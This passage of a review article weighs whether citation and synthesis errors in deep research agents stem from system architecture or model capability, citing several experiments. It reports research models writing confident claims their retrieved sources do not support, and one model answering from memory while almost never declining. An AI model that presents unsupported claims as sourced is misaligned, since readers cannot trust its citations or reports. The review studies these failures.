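Rasheed and colleagues argue that citation errors come from the architecture of research systems and that neither larger models nor better training can fix them. Search tools measure the similarity between a page and a claim, which is the same in both directions, but support is one-way because a page can support a claim without the claim supporting everything on the page.

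This is a better explanation of why a search returns near-miss pages than of why a model misuses them, because a model that has the page can read the text and compare it with the claim. In the *Chaining the Evidence* experiment, the number of supported facts changed with the reward while the agent's architecture stayed the same, which also weakens the argument about training.

Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer errors, particularly in planning, but argue that these models still write confident, unsupported text. They add that even when a report is correct, a reader needs to know which source supports each claim. They propose that systems store explicit links between claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

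Hirsch and colleagues give more weight to the model's capability, because TrajectoryKit, which used a small model, made mostly hallucination errors, while the two systems with stronger orchestrators made mostly citation errors. But this was not a controlled comparison, and a stronger model did not guarantee good citations, since a flaw in MS-Agent's design left internal codes in its reports.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* describes a more direct test that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's open-source system and left the rest unchanged. Three patterns barely changed across 20 questions. Errors that spread late in the run went from 43.4% to 42.7%, use of early evidence from 38.9% to 39.4%, and the correlation measuring preference for repeated information from 0.515 to 0.496. The researchers conclude that these patterns come from the system's workflow.

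The test does not show that GPT-5 made as many unsupported claims as GPT-4o, because it measured patterns in the errors, not how many there were. If a stronger model cut spreading errors from 100 to 50 and late errors from 43 to 21, the late share would hardly change. The preference for repeated information may also come partly from how the researchers counted groups of passages, which a new model would not change.

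Training and model choice seem to affect synthesis errors, but so does what the system gives the model to read. Singha Roy and colleagues showed that giving the model full documents and instructions more than halved the share of overstated conclusions. The evidence therefore doesn't support a purely architectural explanation of synthesis errors.

A more capable model is not enough to fix retrieval errors. Chandradevan and colleagues gave every Claude model the same search tool and the same incomplete collection. On the questions in the table, Opus 5.5 answered correctly from memory 41.6% of the time, compared with 14.8% for Haiku 4.5. But the retrieved pages did not support these correct answers from Opus 5.5, and it almost never declined to answer.
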